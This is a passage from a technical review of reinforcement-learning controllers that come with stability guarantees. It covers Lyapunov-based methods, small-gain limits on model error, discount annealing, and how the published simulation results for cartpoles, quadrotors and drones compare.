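| Cartpole, tracking | 112.9 ± 52 | 115.8 ± 43 | +3% |
| 2D quadrotor, stabilisation | 123.9 ± 16 | 113.1 ± 15 | −9% |
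| 2D quadrotor, tracking | 195.6 ± 11 | 180.5 ± 14 | −8% |
| 3D quadrotor, stabilisation | 165.7 ± 23 | 150.8 ± 5 | −9% |
| 3D quadrotor, tracking | 147.3 ± 10 | 125.5 ± 7 | −15% |

The spread was smaller on five of the six tasks, but the mean fell on all four quadrotor tasks. This doesn't fit the abstract's claim that the constrained versions improve on or match SAC in stabilisation. With only five seeds, the drop in 3D tracking is the only difference in means that is clearly larger than chance would explain. A variant that penalised the average increase in V at full strength from the start did better on the cartpole, with returns of about 132 and 141 and a spread of 1. Putting V into the reward lowered returns on the 3D quadrotor by more than 90 per cent.

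A penalty does not guarantee stability, because the learner can accept the penalty in exchange for more reward. In the earlier example of a three-step cost with a high weight on control effort, the best gain was 0.12. Adding the increase in V over the first step from x = 1 to that cost raises the best gain to 0.16, but the state still grows by 4 per cent per step. With a weight of 1.8 or more on the penalty, the best gain is 0.2, and the state neither grows nor shrinks. Larger weights change nothing, because the penalty is already zero. Kushwaha and Biron treat a V that never rises as proof of asymptotic stability, but such a V can also stay constant.

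The penalty also depends on the fitted model rather than the plant. The fitted models of the cartpole and the 3D quadrotor were unstable, with growth factors of 1.31 and 1.16 per step, so the researchers divided each state matrix by its growth factor to make V well behaved. On the one-state plant, the same step would replace 1.2 with 1. A gain of 0.1 would then appear to shrink the state by 10 per cent per step, when the state would actually grow by 10 per cent. Fitting error may explain some of the growth in the fitted models, but an upright pole is itself unstable.

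### Certificates from a finite number of runs

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee*, try to certify a policy without any model. They record M independent runs of T steps and average

L(next) − L(now) + α₃c

where L is a Lyapunov function and c is the squared size of the state, capped at c̄. L may be at most α₂c. If the average is below −ε and the runs are long enough, the theorem gives a lower bound on the probability that the expected squared state tends to zero. The bound approaches 1 as M and T grow.

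The theorem assumes that the starting states cover a neighbourhood of the equilibrium and that the state's distribution settles to a unique long-run distribution at a known minimum rate. These assumptions include much of what the engineer wants to find out. For example, the state of the one-state plant never settles to any distribution when k = 0.1.

There is also a more basic problem, which is that the theorem's conditions contradict each other. When the changes in L are added up over a run, everything cancels except the first and last values. Since L is never negative and never exceeds α₂c̄, the average can't be lower than −α₂c̄/T. Yet the condition on the length of the runs requires

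ε ≥ (α₂ + α₃)c̄ / T^(1−γ)

where γ lies between 0 and 1 and describes how slowly the distribution settles. The right side is always larger than α₂c̄/T. With the paper's settings of T = 250, c̄ = 1,000 and α₃ = 0.005, L would have to fall by at least 4α₂ + 0.02 per step on average, but it can fall by at most 4α₂. As stated, the theorem can therefore never certify a controller.

The learning algorithm that Han and colleagues derived from this test still did well in simulation. It steadied a cartpole from all the plotted starting states, whereas the standard REINFORCE algorithm left the pole oscillating and the cart away from its target. A corrected theorem would still cover only one fixed policy, not those tried before it. It would also have to account for repeated testing, since the algorithm tests policies until one passes, which makes a pass by chance more likely.

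### Learning the Lyapunov function too

Most of these methods need a Lyapunov function at the start, but Pauli and Barreau (2026) learn one together with the controller in *Joint Learning of Control Lyapunov Functions and Controllers via Stable-by-Design Surrogates*. They assume that the plant has the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u with f and g known, and that a linear feedback −Kx stabilises its linearisation. Their Lyapunov function V is the squared distance between G(x) and G(0), where G is a network that can stretch or shrink distances only within fixed limits. For every setting of the weights, V is therefore zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else and unbounded far away, so the only Lyapunov condition left to learn is that V decreases along trajectories.

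The controller adds a correction to −Kx wherever the linear feedback doesn't lower V fast enough. Take ẋ = x³ + u with V = x² and K = 1, and let the required speed towards zero be 0.5x². At x = 2 the linear feedback gives ẋ = 6, so the state diverges. A correction of −8 would give the required ẋ = −2. The published formula gives a slightly smaller correction because it includes a small constant ε to prevent division by zero where the command has almost no effect on V. With ε = 1 the correction is about −7.5 and ẋ is about −1.5, so V still falls, but more slowly than required.

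Training reduces this shortfall at randomly chosen states. Near the equilibrium, the correction is much smaller than the linear feedback, so the closed loop is locally exponentially stable throughout training. The region of attraction can still shrink from one update to the next, as in Furieri's local theorem.

Global stability requires the shortfall to stay below the required speed at every state outside the local region. In the example, a short calculation confirms this for all x, but for a neural network it must be verified after training. Pauli and Barreau tested the method on two systems with two state variables each. Their random search found no states where no command could lower the learned V, but they don't regard this as a formal certificate.

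### Wrappers around an existing policy

A wrapper leaves the policy unchanged and corrects its commands as the plant runs. On the one-state plant, it could require every command to bring the next state, ignoring the disturbance, within 0.9|x| of zero. At x = 1, this allows commands between −2.1 and −0.3. If the policy gives −0.1, the wrapper applies −0.3.

A wrapper that checks each of the policy's commands, and corrects any outside a permitted range, keeps the closed loop stable whatever the policy does, during and after training. The engineer needs a model and a Lyapunov function to work out that range, and enough computing power to check every command. If the model is uncertain, the range has to be narrower. A simpler wrapper switches to a backup controller when a command fails the check.

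Cao and colleagues note that the network typically has no information about such a filter, and that nothing certifies the network's weights. The filter can also stall learning. In the example, all gains below 0.3 produce the same run, so the cost is flat there and policy gradient can't improve the gain.

### Structural rules for particular plants

For some plants, a simple rule about the shape of the policy makes further checks unnecessary. Voltage control in local power grids is an example. Solar inverters can raise or lower the voltage by changing their reactive power, the part of alternating current that carries no net energy. Let the vector e contain the voltage deviations at the inverters. A simple linear model is

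e(t+1) = e(t) − X φ(e(t))

where X is a symmetric positive definite matrix that describes how each inverter affects the voltages. Each component of φ depends only on the voltage at its own inverter. The rule is that each component must be zero at zero deviation and increase with the voltage, with a slope below 2/λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of X.

The Lyapunov function V = eᵀX⁻¹e shows why this works. One step changes V by

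−2eᵀφ + φᵀXφ

The last term is at most λ times the sum of the squared corrections. Each correction has the same sign as its voltage deviation and is less than 2/λ times as large. The last term is therefore smaller than 2eᵀφ, so V falls until all deviations are zero.

The slope limit matters because the inverters affect one another. Suppose each of two inverters changes its own voltage by 2 units and its neighbour's by 1 unit per unit of reactive power. The largest eigenvalue is 3, which limits the slope to 0.67. With a slope of 0.8, either inverter would stabilise its own voltage if the other did nothing. When both act, however, a deviation shared by both voltages changes sign and grows by 40 per cent at every step.

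A small network with one input can be built to satisfy the rule for every setting of its parameters, so gradient descent needs no projection. The engineer needs only an upper bound on λ, not the exact entries of X. However, the policy has no memory, the inverters do not communicate, and the proof covers only the linear model of the grid.

The methods compare as follows:

| Method | What must be known | Kind of guarantee | Does it hold during training? |
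|---|---|---|---|
| Region certified with a Gaussian process (Berkenkamp and colleagues) | Bounds on model error and smoothness, V, a locally stabilising policy | Region of attraction, with high probability | Yes, under the theorem's assumptions |
| Projection onto matrix inequalities (Junnarkar and colleagues) | Linear model, with bounds on any nonlinear parts | Exponential stability | Yes, for the model |
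| Sampled weight-space projection (Cao and colleagues) | Stabilising backup with its V, safe means of testing updates | Asymptotic stability if the conditions hold at every state | Checked only at the test states |
| Lyapunov penalty (Kushwaha and Biron) | Data from a working controller | None for the plant | No |
| Finite-sample certificate (Han and colleagues) | Rate at which the state distribution settles, bounds on L | Intended to be probabilistic, but the conditions conflict | No |
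| Joint learning of V and controller (Pauli and Barreau) | Exact model, locally stabilising feedback | Local exponential stability, global only after verification | Local part only |
| Wrapper around a policy | Model and V, or a backup controller and a switching test | V falls at every step, apart from disturbances | Yes, while the wrapper is active |
| Monotone voltage policy | Linear grid model, upper bound on λ | Asymptotic stability | Yes, for the linear model |

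## What if the model is wrong or no stabilising controller is known?

Most of the guarantees so far depend on an accurate model and on a controller that already stabilises the plant. The guarantee can still hold if the model is wrong, but the error limits how strongly the learned part of the controller may react. Having no stabilising controller is a harder problem, because the learner may have to run unstable trials before any guarantee applies.

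### How model error closes a loop

With an exact model, the disturbances that the controller reconstructs don't depend on its own commands. Suppose instead that the one-state plant really grows by 30 per cent per step, while the model still has a factor of 1.2. With the base gain of 0.7, the plant is x(t+1) = 0.6 x(t) + ũ(t) + w(t), and the controller reconstructs

ŵ(t) = w(t) + 0.1 x(t)

The state has entered the signal that Q receives. With the simplest Q, ũ(t) = q ŵ(t−1), the closed loop becomes

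x(t+1) = 0.6 x(t) + 0.1q x(t−1) + w(t) + q w(t−1)

which is stable only for q between −10 and 4. With an exact model, q = 100 was wasteful but stable. Now it more than triples the state at every step.

Furieri and colleagues derive a limit of this kind for nonlinear plants. Let Δ(x, u) be the difference between the true plant and the model, with gain γ_Δ. Let γ_F be the gain of the true plant, including any base controller, and γ_M the gain of the learned operator M, which computes the added command u from ŵ. The reconstructed disturbance is ŵ = w + Δ(x, u), so three inequalities hold:

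‖ŵ‖ ≤ ‖w‖ + γ_Δ (‖x‖ + ‖u‖)

‖x‖ ≤ γ_F (‖u‖ + ‖w‖)

‖u‖ ≤ γ_M ‖ŵ‖

Substituting the second and third into the first gives

‖ŵ‖ ≤ (1 + γ_Δ γ_F) ‖w‖ + γ_Δ (γ_F + 1) γ_M ‖ŵ‖

If the factor in front of the last ‖ŵ‖ is below 1, that term can move to the left, which leaves a finite bound on ŵ in terms of w, and therefore on the commands and states too. The condition is

γ_M < 1 / (γ_Δ (γ_F + 1))

For a plant with a gain of 4, an error gain of 0.1 allows a learned gain below 2, and an error gain of 0.5 allows only one below 0.4. As the error shrinks to zero, the limit goes to infinity, and the search again covers every controller that the exact-model theorem covers. A REN with a suitable Lipschitz bound stays within the limit for every setting of its parameters.

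The guarantee becomes much weaker as the learned gain approaches the limit. With a plant gain of 4 and an error gain of 0.1, the reconstructed disturbance is guaranteed to be at most 2.8 times as large as the real one when the learned gain is 1. When the learned gain is 1.9, this bound rises to 28 times.

The condition is also conservative because it uses only the sizes of the responses. In the one-state example, γ_F is 2.5, so the formula allows |q| below about 2.86, while the true range is −10 to 4. Part of this gap arises because the formula allows for errors that depend on the command. The error in the example depends only on the state, so we can drop the 1 from the formula, which raises the limit on |q| to exactly 4.

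The theorem requires the base controller to stabilise the true plant, not just the model, because γ_F is the gain of the true plant. If the true growth factor were 1.8, the base gain of 0.7 would leave a multiplier of 1.1, and the state would diverge even with q = 0. The theorem also requires the error to have a finite gain. An error that grows like x² has no finite gain over all states, so the theorem could help with such a plant only after someone has shown that the state stays within a known region. The theorem covers only stability. According to Furieri and colleagues, how much performance the best policy loses through model error is an open question outside the linear-quadratic case.

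### Different limits for slow and fast signals

A single gain limit has to hold for the worst possible signal, which may matter little for the task. In the example, the path from ũ back to ŵ has a gain of 0.1/(1 − 0.6) = 0.25 for a constant signal, but only 0.1/(1 + 0.6) ≈ 0.06 for a signal that changes sign at every step. Q could therefore safely react four times as strongly to the alternating signal as to the constant one.

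A fixed filter can make use of this by giving the learned system ŵ(t) − 0.6 ŵ(t−1) instead of ŵ(t). The filter weakens slow signals and strengthens fast ones so that the loop is equally sensitive to all of them. The learned system may now have a gain of up to 10, which limits the combined gain of the filter and learned system to 4 for constant signals, as before, and 16 for alternating ones. An engineer who doesn't know the true factor of 0.6 can't build this ideal filter and has to choose one that works for every plausible plant.

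Barbara and colleagues prove the general version. They place fixed stable filters before and after a learnable contracting system, and group the plant, base controller and observer into a second system. The closed loop is contracting and Lipschitz if the second system is contracting and the product of the two systems' Lipschitz bounds is below 1, where the second system's bound is measured through the filters. The result also covers the case where disturbances, not model error, couple the command to the innovations.

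### A cart-pole with an unknown pole mass

Barbara and colleagues tested this on a simulated cart-pole, in which a cart balances a pole by moving back and forth. They used the linearised equations with a 1 kg cart, a 10 m pole and time steps of 0.02 seconds. The controller was not given the pole's mass, which could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.35 kg.

The base controller was an LQG controller designed for a mass of 0.2 kg. The researchers gave its observer noise settings quite different from the true noise so that the controller would stabilise the plant over the whole mass range. Every policy trained on batches of 64 random masses with random starting states, using exact gradients of the quadratic cost from the simulator. The learned part of the main policy was a REN that took innovations as input, with a Lipschitz bound from the small-gain calculation.

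The filter in front of the REN was

(s + 3)⁴ / (0.0005 (s + 50)⁴)

where s is the frequency variable of a continuous-time system, and the REN behind it had a Lipschitz bound of 1.7. Before conversion to discrete time, the two together limit the learned part's gain to about 0.04 for constant signals, 6 at 10 radians per second and over 800 at 50. Without a filter, the small-gain calculation allowed 120 at every frequency. So the filter gives up a lot of slow correction in return for fast correction, which is what catches a tipping pole.

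The main comparison was with a residual policy, which adds a network to the same base controller but feeds it the measurements instead of the innovations. The added network was a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a common recurrent architecture with no stability guarantee. The REN policy converged quickly and smoothly to a nearly optimal cost. The residual LSTMs often became unstable during training, causing their cost to spike.

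The difference was larger beyond the training horizon. The REN policy remained stable in much longer runs, while residual LSTMs that seemed stable over the training horizon diverged in runs six times as long. The unstable runs were those with light poles. At the lightest mass, the two policies behaved almost identically over the training horizon and the LSTM's motion grew only afterwards, so a test of that length would have missed the instability.

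Barbara and colleagues also compared costs across the mass range in runs eight times as long as those in training. The REN policy's cost was very close to that of a time-invariant LQG controller designed for the true mass, which the REN policy was not given. An LQG controller designed for the true mass with a time-varying observer gain did somewhat better. An LQG controller designed for 0.2 kg did not match the REN policy over the range. The researchers suggest that the REN learned to adapt to the mass during a run. This is plausible because the innovations carry information about the mass, but the experiment doesn't show the mechanism directly.

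They then removed one component at a time. All four policies in this table have a stability guarantee:

| Learned part | Reacts to | Filter | Lipschitz bound | Cost after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear REN | Innovations | Yes | 1.7 | Near-optimal |
| Linear system | Innovations | Yes | 1.7 | Much higher |
| Nonlinear REN | Innovations | No | 120 | Higher |
| Nonlinear REN | Measurements | Yes | 0.15 | Far higher |

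The last row, where the network reacts to measurements instead of innovations, shows the benefit of the Youla form. Commands affect the measurements much more than they affect the innovations, because the observer predicts most of their effect. The small-gain theorem therefore permits much less gain in a network that reacts to measurements. Its filter was also 20 times weaker, so its permitted gain was over 200 times smaller at every frequency.

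Feedforward networks and LSTMs trained without a base controller did worse, and neither reliably found stabilising policies, even after a sweep over learning rates. The LSTMs that succeeded reached a similar cost to the REN policy but took many more training epochs, and the best of them still diverged beyond the training horizon. Barbara and colleagues concede that longer training or more tuning might fix this.

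The experiment is a favourable case for the Youla form because the plant is linear, only one parameter is uncertain, and the base controller already works for all its possible values. A tight bound on the gain from commands to innovations would be much harder to get for a complicated robot, and Barbara and colleagues name this as the critical quantity for future work.

### Building the internal model from data

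Lawrence and colleagues build their internal model from inputs and outputs recorded during exploration, without equations for the plant. The conference version, *A modular framework for stabilizing deep reinforcement learning control* (Lawrence, Loewen and colleagues, 2023), arranges these data in a Hankel matrix, whose columns are overlapping windows of the data.

A small example shows why this works. Take the stable plant x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + u(t), start at 0, and apply the inputs 1 and 0. The state goes to 1 and then 0.5. Each step gives one column, listing the state, the input and the next state:

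(0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0.5)

For x = 2 and u = 3, three times the first column plus twice the second gives (2, 3, 4). The predicted next state, 4, is correct, and the calculation didn't estimate the factor of 0.5. When the sensors don't measure the state, longer windows of past inputs and outputs replace it. The difference between the prediction and the next measurement is the signal that Q needs.

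The record has to be varied enough. If the inputs had come from the fixed feedback u = −0.2x with no exploration, the columns would be (1, −0.2, 0.3) and (0.3, −0.06, 0.09), which are multiples of each other, so no combination gives x = 2 with u = 3. Willems' fundamental lemma, the theorem behind such methods, gives the amount of variation that is enough for a controllable linear plant without noise. For one input, four states and windows of ten steps, the record must have at least 27 steps, and the input must be persistently exciting, meaning that its own Hankel matrix with 14 rows has no redundant row.

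With noise, the calculation is no longer exact. If the sensor reads 0.6 instead of 0.5 in the example, the prediction becomes 4.2, just as if the plant's factor were 0.6. With a third noisy column, the three columns could combine to match any next state, so the method needs a rule such as least squares to choose one combination. Lawrence and colleagues analyse the stability of their data-driven models under noise. For the controller, this error is model error, and a misreading of 0.1 closes the same loop through Q as the wrong growth factor did earlier. More data reduce the error and so allow a larger learned gain.

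Recordings don't remove the need for a base controller when the plant is unstable, and long recordings of an unstable plant are only possible while something stabilises it. If the plant is already stable, a learner can do without a model altogether. Furieri, Shenoy and colleagues (2025), in *MAD*, split the command into a magnitude and a direction:

u(t) = |M(ŵ)(t) + a(t)| · D(x(t))

Here D is a neural network whose output never exceeds 1 in magnitude, and a is a signal that depends on the starting state and fades over time. If the model is partly wrong, M must meet the same small-gain condition as before. Without a model, M is omitted and the command is |a(t)| D(x(t)). This command fades whatever D outputs, so it can't destabilise a stable plant.

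The test simulated two vehicles passing through a narrow corridor without colliding, under a base controller that already steered each one to its target. The policy without a model performed almost as well as a standard network, including when the vehicles swapped starting positions, though it learned more slowly than the version with a model. Its obvious weakness on long runs is that once a(t) has faded, only the base controller responds to a later disturbance.

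### Where the first controller comes from

For many machines, engineers can design the first controller with standard methods. *A robust stability approach to robot reinforcement learning* (Friedrich and Buss, 2017) constructs its set of stabilising controllers from only a little model knowledge. It starts with a proportional-derivative controller, which pushes each joint towards its target according to the joint's position error and speed.

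Another option is to learn a model and design a controller for it, but a model that looks accurate can be useless for designing one. In *Learning Stabilizing Latent Feedback Controllers via Multi-Step Backward Losses*, Lutkus, Lindemann and Tu (2026) simulated a flexible arm that had to balance upright. The arm had 20 sections and 40 state variables, but only one unstable motion. From 2,000 two-second recordings, they trained two models that compress the state into a few numbers, and designed an LQR controller for each.

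The first model was trained to predict its own compressed state, and its controller let the arm hit the ground within 0.46 seconds. The model had left out the unstable motion. Its training objective allowed this because a compressed state that omits that motion can be very easy to predict. The second model was also trained to reconstruct the full state over many steps, and its controller brought the arm upright from bends of up to 122 degrees.

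For linear plants, Lutkus and colleagues prove that reconstruction over a long enough horizon is sufficient, provided the compressed state has enough dimensions to represent every motion that doesn't decay. They also show that reconstruction over a single step is not sufficient, by constructing a case in which no gain that stabilises the model stabilises the plant.

### Discount annealing

A learner can also search for the first stabilising controller by policy gradient if the cost is finite at its starting point, and discounting can make it finite. In the running example with k = 0, the discounted cost is finite when the discount factor δ is below 1/1.2² ≈ 0.694. The discounted cost equals the undiscounted cost of a plant with the smaller multiplier √δ (1.2 − k) instead of 1.2 − k.

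Discount annealing starts with such a δ, improves the controller, raises δ, and repeats. It can always raise δ a little, because a finite cost means that δ(1.2 − k)² is below 1, and a slightly larger δ keeps it below 1. *Benefits of Linear Dynamic State Feedback in Co-stabilization* (Zeng, Ozay and Sznaier, 2026) uses a rule that computes a safe increase from the current cost. For a plant with one state, the rule moves δ a chosen fraction of the way to 1/(1.2 − k)², the value at which the cost of the current gain becomes infinite.

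With the penalty x² + u², annealing is almost too easy, since the best gain for δ = 0.5 already stabilises the plant. The penalty x² + 10u², under which low discount factors led to an unstable optimum, shows the procedure better:

| Stage | δ | Best gain | Multiplier per step | Cost stays finite for δ below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0 (not optimised) | 1.20 | 0.694 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.06 | 0.897 |
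| 2 | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.78 | any discount |

The controller is stabilising after the second stage, so ordinary policy gradient can continue the search without a discount. Starting with δ = 0.89 at k = 0 would have given an infinite cost and no usable gradient.

The discount changes how the learner scores a run but does not affect the plant's behaviour. To estimate the cost at k = 0 and δ = 0.5 to within 1 per cent, a learner needs 15 terms of the sum. By the last term the actual state has grown nearly 13-fold, which is harmless in a simulator.

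### One controller for several plants

When a learner doesn't know which plant it is controlling, it would benefit from a single controller that stabilises all the candidates. Finding one is called co-stabilisation. The base controller for the cart-pole, for example, had to stabilise it across a range of masses.

For two one-state plants with growth factors a₁ and a₂ and the same response to commands, a fixed gain stabilises both only if the factors differ by less than 2. Factors of 1.2 and 3.5 are too far apart, because the first plant needs k between 0.2 and 2.2 and the second needs k between 2.5 and 4.5. Zeng and colleagues prove that a controller that also uses the previous state can handle any difference below 4. For this pair,

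u(t) = −2.35 x(t) − 0.5 x(t−1)

works. Under either plant, the state oscillates and shrinks by about 29 per cent per step on average. A linear controller with enough memory can stabilise any such pair, however large the difference, though the theorem doesn't give the amount of memory needed.

Memory also helps when motor strength is uncertain. With a growth factor of 1.2, a fixed gain can cover motor strengths that differ by a ratio of up to 11. In numerical tests, this range grew as Zeng and colleagues let the controller use more past states. They searched for the gains using random perturbations and discount annealing. The usual convex method, which looks for one quadratic Lyapunov function that works for all the plants, reached a ratio of 10.99, and adding memory can't improve its result.

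No linear controller, with or without memory, can stabilise both a plant with growth factor 1.2 and the same plant with its motor wired backwards. A nonlinear controller can stabilise both by giving a small push, measuring which way the state moves, and choosing the sign of its feedback accordingly. This is a simple form of learning, and it only works if the effect of the push can be distinguished from the noise.

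### How much data it takes to stabilise an unknown plant

The learner needs very little data to stabilise the one-state plant. If it knows how commands act but not the growth factor, it can watch a single step from x = 1 and use the ratio of the new state to the old as its gain. Any estimate within 1 of the true factor gives a stabilising controller, so the gain still works if a disturbance of 0.1 affects that step.

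Zeng and colleagues describe earlier lower bounds showing that, for certain families of linear plants, the number of samples needed to stabilise an unknown plant grows exponentially with the number of states. The bounds depend on how hard the candidate plants are to tell apart and whether one controller can stabilise them all. If two plants produce nearly the same data but need different controllers, the learner must collect enough data to distinguish them.

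One such family is a chain of n states. The command enters at the last state, is multiplied by a factor v below 1 as it passes from each state to the next, and finally reaches the first state, which grows by a factor r per step. The sign with which it arrives is unknown. By then the command has shrunk to vⁿ of its original size, or about a thousandth for v = 0.5 and ten states. At this v, each additional state halves the effect and so roughly quadruples the number of noisy measurements needed to detect it. Zeng and colleagues prove that no single linear controller, however much memory it has, stabilises the chain for both signs. Memory therefore may not remove the exponential growth in measurements here.

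Memory does help in a second hard family. The two candidate plants again consist of such chains, but in one of them the command also acts directly on the unstable state, with a small strength. For r = 2, v = 0.25 and ten states, a strength of 0.001 is enough to prevent any single gain matrix from stabilising both plants, but a linear controller with memory can. The learner then wouldn't need to tell the plants apart. Zeng and colleagues suggest that this could reduce the number of samples needed, but they don't prove it.

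These bounds describe worst cases. A machine whose motor acts on its unstable part with only a thousandth of its strength would be hard to control even with a perfect model, and an engineer would probably move the motor. Still, the bounds mean that no learner can be guaranteed to stabilise every unknown linear plant from a modest amount of data.

### Exploring before there is a guarantee

A learner on real hardware has to rely on short trials and small starting deviations until it has a stabilising controller. In the running example with the input limited to 1, no controller can recover the plant from beyond x = 5. An uncontrolled run from x = 1 passes that point at the ninth step, before the 15 steps needed for the discounted cost estimate. From x = 0.1, 15 steps end near 1.3, where recovery is still possible, but disturbances make up a larger share of the measurements.

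A trial can also be too short to be informative. In the ten-state chain, the first command takes ten steps to reach the unstable state, which grows sixfold in that time if r = 1.2.

The Gaussian-process method for safe exploration by Berkenkamp and colleagues needs a locally stabilising policy to begin with, so it can't help when none is known. Most learners without one start in a simulator, or on a machine with a tether, a soft floor or a person ready to cut the power. A controller learned in a simulator may not stabilise the real plant because of model error, and the first runs on hardware test whether it does. The 2,000 two-second recordings of the flexible arm also came from a simulation. A physical arm can reach the ground in under half a second, so many of those recordings could have ended in a fall on hardware.

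## Does the restriction help or hinder learning?

In most published comparisons, learners that search only among stabilising controllers reach a low cost sooner, and with fewer setbacks, than learners that search more widely. The restricted learners often also start with more knowledge of the plant, which explains a good part of their advantage. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulations of plants with two to four state variables. Most of these experiments also compute exact gradients by differentiating through the simulator, which a learner on a real machine can't do.

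### A cost that rewards doing nothing

Barbara and colleagues tested what happens when the cost takes no account of stability. They returned to their three-state nonlinear plant with its known base controller, trained a REN as Q, and charged only for control effort:

|u| + 500 max(|u| − u_max, 0)

The second term steeply penalises inputs beyond a soft limit u_max. The policy with the lowest penalty is u = 0, however the state evolves.

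Like the earlier penalties that tolerate divergence, a cost of |u| summed over three steps leads an unrestricted learner out of the stabilising set. When the one-state plant starts at x = 1, a gain of 0.7 has a cost of 1.225 and a gain of 0 has a cost of zero. A learner that keeps the base gain of 0.7 and adjusts q can't switch the control off. Its best choice is q = −0.5, which has a cost of 1.2 and brings the state to zero in one step. With the restriction, an engineer doesn't have to add and tune a penalty on the state.

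In simulations with ten random seeds, the learned policies had a much lower control cost than the base controller. They kept the input near zero, let it exceed the soft limit only slightly and briefly, and kept the plant stable. But the base controller was the only baseline, so the simulations don't show how often an unrestricted learner would have failed.

With u = 0, the closed loop is unstable only for large deviations, although Barbara and colleagues call it unstable. The linearised plant is stable without any input, so small deviations from the equilibrium die out. The uncontrolled plant has a second equilibrium at x₁ = x₃ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and the state diverges when it starts at x₁ = x₃ = 2 and x₂ = 0. An unrestricted learner could therefore learn to apply no input and pass every test that starts close to the first equilibrium.

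### An optimum next to the edge

For their LQG experiment, Barbara and colleagues chose a classic two-state plant whose optimal controller is barely stable:

ẋ₁ = x₁ + x₂ + w

ẋ₂ = x₂ + u + w

y = x₁ + v

The cost rate was 10⁶(x₁ + x₂)² + u², and the disturbances were strong. With these settings, before conversion to discrete time, a 0.003 per cent increase in the strength of the input would destabilise the optimal closed loop.

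A simulation experiment compared two kinds of policy that add a REN to the same detuned LQG controller. The first kind feeds the REN the innovations, which guarantees stability. The second kind, the residual policies, feeds it the measurements and has no such guarantee. Training used ten seeds, and each run lasted 100 seconds. The policies with guaranteed stability converged smoothly to a nearly optimal cost. The residual policies' cost fluctuated widely and never came close to that level. A slightly lower learning rate left them hardly better than the base controller, and a higher one made the fluctuations worse.

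Some residual policies were visibly unstable during training. Others, taken after 1,500 and 4,000 epochs, outperformed the base controller over 100 seconds but diverged in longer runs. Barbara and colleagues attribute the failures to unstable policies lying next to the optimum, so a learner that approaches the optimum also approaches them.

The cost function also makes the instability harder to detect. It penalises x₁ + x₂ heavily, but gives very little penalty to a state with x₂ = −x₁, which the input u = x₁ holds in place. Under the optimal controller, such an offset takes about 1,000 seconds to shrink to 37 per cent of its size. If a policy made the offset grow at the same rate instead, it would be only about 10 per cent larger at the end of a 100-second training run, but 22,000 times larger after 10,000 seconds. The two policies would therefore get almost the same score in training. With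 the Youla form, the score doesn't need to separate them, because no setting of the REN's parameters makes the closed loop unstable.

### A cart-pendulum among obstacles

Furieri compared three policies on a simulated cart that carries an upright pendulum. The cart had to move from near position −2 to 0 while the tip of the pendulum avoided two circular obstacles. Every policy added a learned part to the same LQR gain. This part was a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which has no memory, in one baseline and an LSTM in the other. The third policy used his locally stabilising parameterisation. All three had about 7,300 parameters and were trained with the same optimiser settings and five seeds each.

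The stabilising policy reached a lower training loss in fewer episodes than either baseline, but the LSTM had reached a comparable loss by the end of training. One of the five MLP seeds failed because of instability, and two more had severe jumps in cost. Furieri left the failed seed out of the training curves, which makes the MLP look better than it was.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the guarantee, because only the stabilising policy contained a model of the plant. That policy also had its own LSTM, which scaled the learned correction. The guarantee is local, and a start near −2 has not been shown to lie inside the region of attraction. The starting states had a standard deviation of only 0.05, so the experiment is also a weak test of how well the policies generalise.

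### A drone in the wind

*Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees* (Pries and Ryll, 2025) reports the only flight test. The drone has a conventional layered controller. A position controller computes the acceleration the drone needs, an attitude controller tilts the drone to produce it, and a third program divides the thrust among the four motors. A REN adds a correction to the acceleration command only. Its inputs are the upcoming part of the target trajectory and the difference between the measured state and a model's one-step-ahead prediction.

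Pries and Ryll's argument supports narrower stability guarantees than the universal ones they claim. It requires an exact model, full state measurement and bounded disturbances that don't depend on the state. It also assumes that the conventional controller already makes the whole drone contracting, but the proof they cite for a geometric controller of this general type shows convergence from almost every starting state, which is a weaker property than contraction. Motor limits weaken the argument further, and several test trajectories deliberately exceeded those limits. They note that the REN needs a suitable Lipschitz bound if the model is wrong, but they state none for the network they trained.

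They trained the REN in simulation on 100,000 smooth looping trajectories, with random forces of up to 20 newtons. They then compared the complete controller with the conventional controller alone and with nonlinear model predictive control. On trajectories within the motors' limits, all three tracked about equally well in calm conditions. On three trajectories beyond those limits, adding the REN reduced the conventional controller's error by at least 40 per cent, though predictive control did better on two of them.

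The REN helped most against disturbances. Under a 15-newton force, roughly twice the drone's weight, the learned controller crashed on one of 30 simulated trajectories, the conventional controller on two and predictive control on eight. Part of this gain may come from ordinary disturbance compensation. The conventional position controller has no integral term, which is the standard way to correct for a steady push, and only the learned controller was trained with such forces.

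Pries and Ryll flew a real drone along one racing trajectory in strong wind, and the learned controller followed it more closely than the two baselines. The controller was trained in simulation and did not train further on the drone, so the flight tested the transfer from simulator to hardware. It provides no evidence about stability during training.

### Why restricted learning might be faster

One of several reasons researchers give for the faster learning concerns gradients over long runs. Differentiating through a run multiplies a parameter's effect at each step. On the one-state plant, started at x = 1 with k = 0.1, a small change in k changes x(50) by more than 5,000 times that amount. With the base gain of 0.7, a change in q never changes any state by more than the change in q. Training averages gradients over a batch of runs, so the gradient from one diverging run can outweigh all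 the others.

Stability also makes short training runs more informative. Furieri points out that once a trajectory enters a region where it decays exponentially, the cost omitted by stopping after time T shrinks exponentially with T. For k = 0.7, the first ten steps leave out about a millionth of the cost of an endless run. But a short run is only informative if the closed loop decays quickly compared with the length of the run. The gain k = 0.21 also stabilises the plant, yet ten steps leave out 82 per cent of its cost.

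A learner restricted to stabilising controllers also loses no trials to divergence. In these studies, this mainly saved time and avoided failed seeds, since none trained on hardware.

The base controller helps in a different way, by giving the learner a policy that already works. Pries and Ryll report that their method trained quickly and stably, while an end-to-end neural policy was unstable unless they gradually made the tasks harder, which slowed training. They give no figures for this comparison. The end-to-end policy also had neither the base controller nor the model.

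The restriction can also make learning harder. Furieri and colleagues warn that using reinforcement learning routines with pure disturbance feedback brings new challenges. One difficulty is that, in a run without disturbances, the policy's only nonzero input is the starting state, so it has to produce the rest of the manoeuvre from memory. A soft restriction can also reduce reward, as it did for LC-SAC on the quadrotor.

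The restriction can help learning even without exact gradients. Wang and colleagues also trained with random search, which needs only the costs of trial runs. They report faster convergence to better controllers than with existing methods in their simulations.

### The guarantee or the prior knowledge?

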